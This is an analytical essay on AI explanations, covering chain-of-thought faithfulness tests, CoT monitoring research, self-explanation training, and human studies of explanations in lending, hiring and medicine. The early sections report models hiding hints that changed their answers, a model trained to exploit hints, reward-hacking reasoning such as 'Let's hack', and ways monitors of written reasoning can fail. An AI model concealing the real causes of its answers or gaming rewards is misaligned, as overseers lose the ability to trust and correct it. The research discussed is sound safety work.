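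The score is the proportion of switches to the hinted option for which the text mentions the hint, corrected for chance. Suppose that out of 100 four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option on 30 and to one of the two other options on 10. That is about 5 switches to each of the other options, so about 5 of the 30 were probably chance as well. If the text mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the score is 10 ÷ (30 − 5), or 40 per cent.

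Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including an opinion expressed by the user and what looked like leaked code for grading the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account may still be unfaithful. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

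Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. He used 498 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 of them. Rates of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its number of parameters did.

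The models also mentioned some kinds of hint more often than others. On average, they mentioned the user's opinion in 53.9 per cent of the cases where it had influenced them, but an earlier answer attributed to themselves in only 35.5 per cent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use these explanations, because both kinds of hint are common in ordinary conversations.

Young also searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, a customer who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than an engineer who can read the whole chain.

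Later tests covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes followed incorrect hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than those Chen and colleagues had tested. Every model was more likely to disclose an incorrect hint than a correct one. This may be partly because a model can use a correct hint and also solve the problem properly, but a gap remained after the testers removed questions that the models sometimes got right without a hint. The newest GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but this result is hard to compare with earlier ones because users can see only summaries of these models' chains of thought.

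The rates also depend on how faithfulness is judged. In those later tests, DeepSeek-R1's texts scored much lower for faithfulness when an older model graded them than when a newer one did. Young had found that three ways of classifying his 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The figure of 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore less certain than it looks, although every method found many cases in which the text left out a hint that had changed the answer.

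### How a hint can work without appearing

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that information a model doesn't mention, such as a hint, can influence its choices as it writes its reasoning, while each sentence remains plausible. A reader who looks for gaps in the logic may therefore find none.

Suppose a language model makes three judgements about a loan applicant, concerning her job, her debts and her savings, and refuses her if at least two go against her. All three are borderline, so each has a 50 per cent chance of going against her, and she has a 50 per cent chance of refusal. Now suppose her postcode raises the chance for each judgement to 70 per cent without appearing in the text. Her chance of refusal becomes

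3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

or about 78 per cent. Every sentence in the refusal might be one that the model would often have written about someone from another postcode. The lender could discover the influence by running the model many times with different postcodes, but it could not discover it by reading one explanation carefully.

Hint tests have the same limitation. Researchers can look for the hint in the model's explanation because they put it in the prompt. A real loan application contains hundreds of details, and nobody knows in advance which of them the explanation should mention.

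### Whether an incomplete account is good enough

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer. For a chain of thought to be faithful, they argue, its reasoning must be sound, its conclusion must depend on the steps given, and it must disclose all the relevant causes, though not every internal operation. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret models, as did 16 of the 42 medical papers in their sample. A doctor who relied on a chain of thought might mistake a plausible argument for the model's actual reasons.

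METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, accepts that chains of thought leave things out but disputes how much this matters for safety. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that the clues in earlier tests were so simple that a model had no need to write about them. METR created 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. It then asked each model to work out the clue's answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and counted the clue as needing a chain of thought if the model gave the right answer almost no probability.

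Across 21,272 attempts with such difficult clues, METR found only three in which a model may have both concealed its use of the clue and failed to show its steps. METR's standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The story about the dream is false, so the text fails Chen and colleagues' test, but it passes METR's because it shows the calculation.

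METR also gave a second model the problem and the first model's chain of thought, without the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had really solved the problem. The second model caught 99.3 per cent of the cases in which the first had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. It did almost as well when the clue was simple and the chain of thought often failed to mention it, presumably because the written mathematics did not lead to the answer.

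That is impressive, but even a low rate of false alarms matters when misconduct is rare. If models cheated on 100 of 10,000 problems, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 honest answers, so about one alarm in five would be genuine. As Korbak and colleagues note, the detector can still be useful if it is easy to discard a suspicious answer and ask the model for another. It would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them more open about doing so.

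Scott Emmons and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models. The models sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them. They seldom followed complex hints, and when they did, their written reasoning showed it. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeats the test on recent models from several companies, with questions selected to control for difficulty, and again finds that chains of thought are easier to monitor when the model needs them to complete the task.

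The text a model needs to write is not always informative, however. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments in which monitoring failed although the model could not have reached its answer without writing, so the text was not an after-the-fact rationalisation of an answer the model already had. This can happen because a model may need to write down some steps but not the one a monitor is looking for. For example, a lending model might need a chain of thought to add up thirty separate debts, but not to decide that a guarantee counts as one of them. The text would then contain a correct sum but no reason for including the guarantee.

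The dispute is partly about what a chain of thought is for. A monitor can use it to notice that something is wrong even if the stated reason is false, whereas a loan applicant needs the actual reason for the decision. METR's detector could recognise that a model had not solved a problem honestly, but that alone would not explain to an applicant why the model had refused her a loan. Barez and colleagues are therefore right that chains of thought are not sufficient explanations, and METR's results are good evidence that developers should still read them.

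### How developers could lose this evidence

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, support monitoring models' written reasoning partly because models have often stated their intentions plainly in it. Models exploiting flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack". But the researchers warn that this may not last. If developers reward a model for acceptable-looking reasoning, it may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. Rewarding only correct answers avoids that pressure, but the model's reasoning could then gradually drift from readable English because nothing rewards readability. New designs might also let models do long calculations without writing anything down.

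Showing chains of thought to the public could make them less useful for finding mistakes. Users could report problems, but companies would also have a commercial and legal motive to train the text to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against showing them. A lender that sent every applicant the model's full reasoning would have the same motive, and might end up with text that was more pleasant to read but revealed fewer mistakes.

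They want developers to publish measurements of how easily people can monitor each new model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having another language model rate whether a person could follow the model's written reasoning and whether it covers the reasoning needed for the answer. This takes little enough computation to repeat during training, but it cannot detect when the model did not use a readable and apparently complete argument that it wrote. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

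### Training models to describe themselves

Ordinary training does not compare a model's explanation with its computation, but researchers can do so deliberately. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with public weights, and trained copies of it to describe the results. They asked three types of question:

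- What kind of text activates a particular internal feature?
- How would the output change if activity from another prompt replaced the activity at one point in the network?
- Would the answer change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing?

An experiment can answer each of these questions. For the last one, the researchers delete the hint and run the original model again. If the answer changes when the copy had predicted it would stay the same, the copy was wrong. The applicant could ask a similar question about the loan she guaranteed for her brother, and the lender could check the reply the same way.

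Li and colleagues asked the copy about a feature by inserting the feature's pattern of activity into the copy as if it were a word. Another language model then scored the copy's description against a reference description. The copy scored 76 out of 100 on features left out of training, compared with 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar feature in the training data and 40 for a version of Llama without the special training.

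Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. On a harder task, the models described complete patterns of activity instead of single features, and the scores measured how well each description predicted where the pattern would be active. The copy of the target model scored about 50, compared with 21 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from a different family, and 34 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly nine times as large. They take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But Llama-3-8B, an older relative of the target, scored 49, so the advantage may come mainly from similar internal representations, which a closely related model can share.

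The reference descriptions are another weakness, because they came from an automatic procedure applied to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that can miss much of what a network represents. When Li and colleagues tested how well descriptions of single features predicted the features' activity, the reference descriptions scored 43 and the copy's scored 45. The copy had learned to describe features about as well as existing tools do, but those tools are far from perfect. The original model also remained unchanged, so strictly speaking one model was explaining another.

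A model can report its internal state correctly without detecting it. Suppose a neuron usually responds to the names of cities, and researchers ask a model whether the neuron is active. The model could nearly always be right just by checking the text for city names such as "Paris". To rule this out, researchers can switch the neuron off and leave "Paris" in the text. Only a model that detects the neuron's state will then report that the neuron is inactive.

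*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses interventions of this kind during training, which made a model's reports about its internal signals more accurate, especially on data unlike the training data. The improvement carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training. A model that has learned to report on some of its neurons therefore cannot yet be trusted to report accurately on the rest.

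Researchers disagree about what models can do without such training. In one study cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues report that models recognise random noise added to their internal activity. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald describe the introspection they found as "content-agnostic", which suggests that a model may detect a disturbance without being able to identify its content. A model would need to identify that content to explain why it refused someone a loan.

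### What a written reason can be used for

A lender can treat a model's written reason as a hypothesis to test. If the model writes that it refused the applicant because of the guaranteed loan, the lender can remove that loan from her file and run the model again. The lender should run both versions many times, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. If the model refuses her in 90 of 100 runs with the loan and 20 of 100 without it, the loan made a large difference. If it still refuses her in 88 runs without the loan, the loan probably did not decide the outcome.

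A written reason can also help the loan officer make her own decision. She can check the facts, consider whether the argument is good and, if she accepts it, give it to the applicant as her own reason. How the model arrived at it then matters less, as long as she would have rejected a bad argument.

The lender shouldn't rely on the text alone to meet its legal duties. The EU's highest court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data, and a plausible paragraph does not establish what those were. A factor the paragraph leaves out may still have influenced the decision. If the applicant suspects the model penalised her for her postcode, the lender has to test the model with other postcodes, because a model influenced by hers could easily have written the same paragraph.

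## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A lender can give an accurate explanation that helps nobody. The refused applicant may feel that she understands it and still not know what to change, and a loan officer may read it and make the same decision she would have made without it. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use explanations, but the experiments have measured different things.

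### Feeling that one understands

Some researchers ask people whether they feel they understand a model. Others ask people to predict what the model will do with a new case, or record whether people's decisions improve. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how unreliable the feeling of understanding can be. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how each one worked. When people rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. An applicant who sees a neat chart of her income and debts could easily have the same illusion, because nobody asks her to write out an explanation. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*,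 a review of 229 texts, finds that researchers still usually measure trust by asking people about it, but often measure reliance by watching what people do.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, measured feelings and abilities separately. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter of them received no explanation, and a quarter saw the points that a readable model gave to each of six facts about them. The rest learned that a neural network had refused them, and received either SHAP values or two counterfactuals, one about the size of the loan and one about its length. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each kind of ability:

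| Explanation | Felt able to change the result (1–7) | Right answers about changing it (out of 2) | Felt able to predict other cases (1–7) | Right answers about other cases (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points score | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| SHAP values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

People who saw SHAP values felt more able to get the loan next time but were hardly any better at saying how. This is to be expected, given the proof that an attribution need not reveal the effect of a change. The counterfactuals helped people change the result but made them worse at predicting other cases than people who received no explanation, even though they felt better at it. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew their attention away from everything else. The test covered property and past loans,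 which the counterfactuals had not included.

The low scores are partly due to the model's odd behavior. Asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 would have improved the applicant's chances, which few people would guess. Explanations are most useful in cases like this, where common sense gives the wrong answer.

SHAP did best on a third test, in which people judged whether a fact had counted for or against the applicant. They averaged 1.52 right answers out of 2 with SHAP and 1.36 with the points score, although they felt they understood the points score better. These results are preliminary and come from one imaginary refusal, with about 100 people in each group, but they are still a good reason to distrust any study that relies only on people's own reports of whether an explanation was clear.

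### Predicting a model without noticing its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models made identical predictions, but some used two features and others eight, and only some participants could see the weights. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Participants who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

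This challenges the case for readable models, which assumes that people who can read a rule will notice when it goes wrong. But the engineers who used readable models to correct New York's power-grid data had far more time and knowledge than someone pricing a dozen apartments online. Expertise is still not always enough. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a tool for readable additive models, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed.

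### How much explanations improve decisions

The best overall estimate of the effect on decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. It measured the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 6 points.

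People who had AI advice and explanations did much better than people who had no help (g = 0.52), but most of that benefit could come from the advice. When Haag compared advice plus explanations with advice alone, g was only 0.09, or about one extra right answer in every hundred if the standard deviation is 12 points. It was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation, whether feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases, made no significant difference.

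An average effect close to zero can hide opposing effects that cancel out. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer law school entrance exam questions, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's advice did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve performance further, because they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) also found competing effects among 200 people who classified prices. Explanations directly reduced one harmful kind of reliance on the AI but increased people's trust in its competence.

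Some of the poor results may be due to how researchers design the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the studies had any condition with such feedback.

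Berger and colleagues compared each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If a loan officer is right 70 per cent of the time, her software 85 per cent and the two together 78 per cent, the team counts as 7 points worse than the software, even though she has improved by 8 points. By this measure, teams did worse on average when they had explanations without feedback (g = −0.31) and better when they had both (g = 0.30). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how far to trust the AI.

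The inference is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between different studies. No study in the set randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Only 24 of the 172 results for explanations came from conditions with feedback, and the estimate of 0.30 is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The lesson would also be hard to apply in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid.

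### What two studies without explanations show

Buijsman bases his case against relying on accuracy alone partly on two studies. In the first, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues paid about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the group without explanations, 55.5 per cent of first answers and 53.9 per cent of final ones were right.

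Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose reviews for their experiment so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Someone who followed all of it would have scored 50 per cent, so the participants had good reason to be cautious. Buijsman reports that the AI was 86 per cent accurate, which makes it sound as though people ignored excellent advice, but that figure was the model's accuracy on its test data.

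The study does show that participants couldn't tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer 29.6 per cent of the time when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and 28.1 per cent of the time when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

A second group also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. They switched to the right answer 38.9 per cent of the time and to the wrong one 30.6 per cent of the time, so they could distinguish good advice from bad a little better. Their accuracy rose from 53.9 to 56.3 per cent. The difference in improvement between the groups was statistically significant, but the people with explanations were still not significantly more accurate than they had been on their own. Both groups reported almost the same trust in the AI, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the effect.

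In the second study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose actual ability he knew from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had a tool that was right 75, 85 or 100 per cent of the time. He reports that recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent less time and effort and assessed the applicants less accurately than those with the 75 per cent tool.

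He explains this with a model of effort. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one is worth 0. A careful check always gives the right answer, but the effort subtracts 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8. If the tool is right 75 per cent of the time, following it without checking is worth 0.75, so she checks, and all her decisions are right. If the tool is right 85 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking, and 15 per cent of her decisions are wrong. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the tool gives stronger signals about some applicants than others, so a recruiter checks only the doubtful ones, but the better tool can still lead to worse decisions.

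The measured effect was small. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters made the right choice about 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker tool and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The difference between the two tools was significant only on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, and then only just. Dell'Acqua had also described the tools differently, for example as performing "well" or "very well", so nobody can tell whether the tools' accuracy or the wording mattered. Collins doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but he has more confidence in the findings on time and effort.

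These figures also fit poorly with the idea that the recruiters had stopped paying attention and just followed the tool. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time. They must have overruled it often, and mostly when it was right. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. A lender that did the same would be making fully automated decisions, and its customers could still ask for reasons under the GDPR.

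Both studies are evidence that people rely badly on AI advice, but they provide little evidence that explanations would solve the problem. Dell'Acqua did not test explanations, and the ones Schemmer and colleagues tested made only a small difference.

### Explanations that make advice easier to check

In Dell'Acqua's model, an explanation might do more if it made checking easier. If it reduced the effort of a careful check from 0.2 to 0.1, checking would be worth 0.9, and the recruiter would check even the better tool. An explanation that only made the tool seem more competent would make her more willing to follow it without checking.

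The evidence fits this fairly well. Buijsman cites a few studies, including one by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people relied less on wrong advice when given explanations designed to make the AI's answer easy to check. He also describes a study in which Nicolas Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied answers either with or without explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when it began to make more mistakes.

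Explaining why an AI judged a hotel review fake or genuine does not make the judgement much easier to check. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but a reader still has to decide whether people who write fake reviews tend to use those words. Most people don't know, so even a perfect account of the AI's reasoning would not help them much. If people can't recognise a pattern in a model's mistakes, they do best to follow whichever is more accurate on average, themselves or the model.

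Information about the system can then be more useful than an explanation of its decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews. Telling people how accurate the model was helped them judge when to follow it, and helped more than a heatmap of important words. But stating a model's accuracy does not always change behaviour much. In a study by Ming Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

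Experts may benefit more from learning how a system works in general. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), experts made repeated predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Some first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic. The paper reports that this improved their judgement of their own ability, and that they then delegated more often and more effectively. The explanation helped them decide when to delegate, which is different from helping them check an answer.

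An explanation may help a loan officer mainly by leading her to evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used an AI's explanations more in their decisions also said they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less. The correlations were weak and do not show which came first. But if software tells the officer that an applicant's debts were too high and links to the contract for one of the loans it counted, she can see for herself that the applicant only guaranteed that loan.

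### The dispute in medicine

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" in health care. A heatmap on an X-ray may show which area influenced a diagnosis, but the doctor cannot tell from it whether the diagnosis is right. They thought hospitals should depend on thorough testing instead of explanations for individual patients. The same year, Boris Babic and colleagues called post-hoc explanations fool's gold because they rationalise an output and give doctors only a substitute for understanding.

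Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that doctors can still use them to make better decisions, predict roughly how a system will behave and justify what they decide. Human experts also give reasons that differ from how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons all the time.

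Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw the AI's output with a heatmap were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the output alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The heatmap made the AI's answer much easier to check, because a radiologist can see whether the highlighted area contains a lesion.

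In a harder test, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only an AI's predictions, and others also saw heatmaps meant to explain them. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, but the 2.2-point difference could easily have been due to chance.

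The two studies are compatible. A heatmap can help a doctor confirm a lesion she can see, but it gives much less protection against a model that has learned the wrong rule. Such a model is the more serious problem for patient safety because it can mislead every doctor who uses it. Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore right that a hospital should not rely on explanations to catch a bad model, but Senoner's result is a good reason to give radiologists heatmaps from a model that has already passed its tests.

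Hatherley and colleagues rely for their claim about prediction on a 2021 study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, who found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. Buijsman cites the same study as evidence that explanations do little for people's reliance or performance. Both can be right, since people may learn to predict a model without making better decisions.

The comparison with human experts is less convincing. A patient can ask a doctor further questions, and a stated reason that did not drive the decision can mislead anyone who acts on it. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who says he rejected a proposal for lack of money, but really rejected it because it would affect his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change his mind.

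They suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds, or reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's, to reduce the risk of overconfidence. But Schemmer and colleagues' participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice and still could not tell good advice from bad. They also suggest combining explanations with information about a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses, which is close to what supporters of tests and records want.

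### People who contest real decisions

In nearly all these experiments, people receive advice and then have to make a decision. The refused applicant is in a different position, because the lender has already decided. She needs to know whether to contest the refusal or prepare to apply again, rather than how often to trust the model.

Experiments with online participants are a poor guide to how well a loan applicant would use an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues paid their participants a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each right answer. Someone who needs a loan might spend an evening on the lender's letter and ask a relative or a debt adviser to read it, so she could get more out of an explanation than the experiments suggest. Or she might be too upset or too short of time to use it. John-Mathews put participants in the applicant's place, but they had not lost anything and could not look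 for mistakes in their own records. He planned a further experiment to test whether explanations would help people notice that an algorithm had refused them because they were women.

Experiments also need a right answer so that researchers can score people's decisions. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, but whether a lender should count a guaranteed loan as a debt is debatable. An applicant could benefit greatly from an explanation that mentioned the guarantee, even if it didn't raise anyone's accuracy. Haag's estimate of 0.09 is therefore little evidence for or against the argument from self-advocacy.

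A lender could test the practical side of that argument more directly. It could randomly send some refused applicants a list of reasons and others the same list with a counterfactual and the personal data it had used. It could then count how many in each group found an error, appealed successfully or got a loan within two years.

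## Whether work on explanation takes effort away from understanding

Explanations cost money and time, even when they help the people who receive them. Researchers have to invent the methods, engineers have to build them into a product, and a lender could have spent the same money on testing its model. Critics who call explanation a distraction are making a claim about what people would otherwise have done. They make it in three forms:

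- Researchers spend time on explanation methods that they could have spent on understanding AI systems.
- Organisations offer explanations instead of examining their systems.
- Questions about a single output replace questions about a system's purpose, data and design.

### What researchers work on

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. By its count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 11 per cent gave a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, and 11 per cent included a study with users.

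These figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's roughly 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70 and 96 per cent. Such errors matter most for the small figures. If no paper had a formal definition but the language model wrongly answered "yes" for 12 in every 100, it would have reported that about 12 per cent had one. The 77 per cent would still be a majority after correcting for errors on that scale.

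The counts do suggest that the field has weak foundations. If a paper proposes a method without saying what a good explanation must achieve, nobody can tell whether the method is better than the last one. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. The 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 techniques between them. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

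One could reply that deep learning also produced working methods long before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could at least see predictions improving, whereas explainability has no such clear sign of progress.

None of this measures how much effort explanation has taken away from understanding. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on feature attribution and 100 on internal mechanisms in one year, and 300 and 200 in the next. The share of papers on mechanisms has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, though their number has doubled. To show that attribution drew effort away from mechanisms, one would have to know what the researchers who wrote the 200 extra attribution papers would have done instead, which cannot be learned by counting papers.

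The counts also suggest that feature attribution has not crowded out the study of how models work. About 31 per cent of the papers dealt with concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, 19 per cent with mechanistic interpretability and 18 per cent with feature attribution, though a paper could belong to more than one category. From one year's meeting to the next, the share of mechanistic papers rose at all three conferences (from 18 to 23 per cent, 8 to 17 and 20 to 30), while the share on feature attribution fell at one and hardly changed at the others. The balance differs between fields, however. Among explainability papers at a computer vision conference in 2025, feature attribution was still about three times as common as mechanistic work.

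Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise only methods that claim to help users, developers or other people with a stake in a system. They exempt research that studies the insides of models mainly for scientific understanding. But their 617 papers include such research, so the 77 per cent does not measure how common new methods are in the work they criticise. They also say they do not want anyone to stop developing methods.

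The survey gives some reason to think the effort has been useful. Of the 34 respondents, 26 (76.5 per cent) said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately. More than half had wanted to understand patterns in their data, and more than half to debug or improve a model, so many of them were using explanation to try to understand a system. But 24 of the 34 worked in universities, and people who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer. People can also be enthusiastic about tools they misread, as the study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues showed.

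### Explanation as cover

Suppose a regulator asks a lender whether its model treats people fairly, and the lender replies with a chart of reasons for each refusal. The charts are easy to produce, whereas a proper examination might uncover a fault that the lender would have to fix. By 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues had shown that someone could build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Companies could therefore use explanations to hide discrimination, but this result is not evidence that they do.

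In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman warns that explanations can, intentionally or not, widen the gap in power between the people who build AI systems and the people affected by them. The main study she describes, published in 2020, instead suggests that explanations often don't reach the people affected. Researchers interviewed about 30 people at 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most of these organisations used them internally, so that engineers could check a model and look for misleading correlations. Interviewees said that privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good explanations in real time made it hard to give them to users. That is bad for a refused applicant, but it means most of these organisations were using explanations to examine their systems, not as a substitute for examining them.

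The interviews are weak evidence about whether companies use explanations to deflect questions, because a company that did so would be unlikely to admit it. The same problem affects the survey, in which only three of the 34 respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal. An organisation that wants to avoid an examination can also look cooperative more easily now than in 2020, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any decision with almost no effort.

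People can also accept an explanation instead of examining the model, even when nobody means to deceive. Five of the 34 respondents said they had not checked whether their explanations were correct but expected them to be, because the explanations matched their expectations. An engineer who assumes that a lending model relies on income may see income at the top of a chart and stop looking. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but a lender that made this mistake with a faulty model would keep using it, as would a lender that deliberately hid the fault.

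Newman recommends independent audits and updated liability rules alongside explanations. A lender that must also pass an audit gains much less by offering explanations as a substitute.

### How explanations have exposed hidden faults

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to count, when he was reacting to small movements by his questioners. Researchers use his name for models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons.

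In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a good example from a well-known collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared two classifiers that both recognised horses very accurately on test images. They explained the results with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that works backwards through a model to divide its output among the pixels.

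The explanations for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider. The other classifier used an older technique, and its explanations highlighted the lower left corner of certain pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there that named their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the website Flickr, where people had very often put a copyright mark on photographs of horses.

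The researchers then tested whether the tag mattered. When they cut it out of the horse pictures, the older classifier became much less likely to recognise the horses, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the older classifier's reliance on the tag, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

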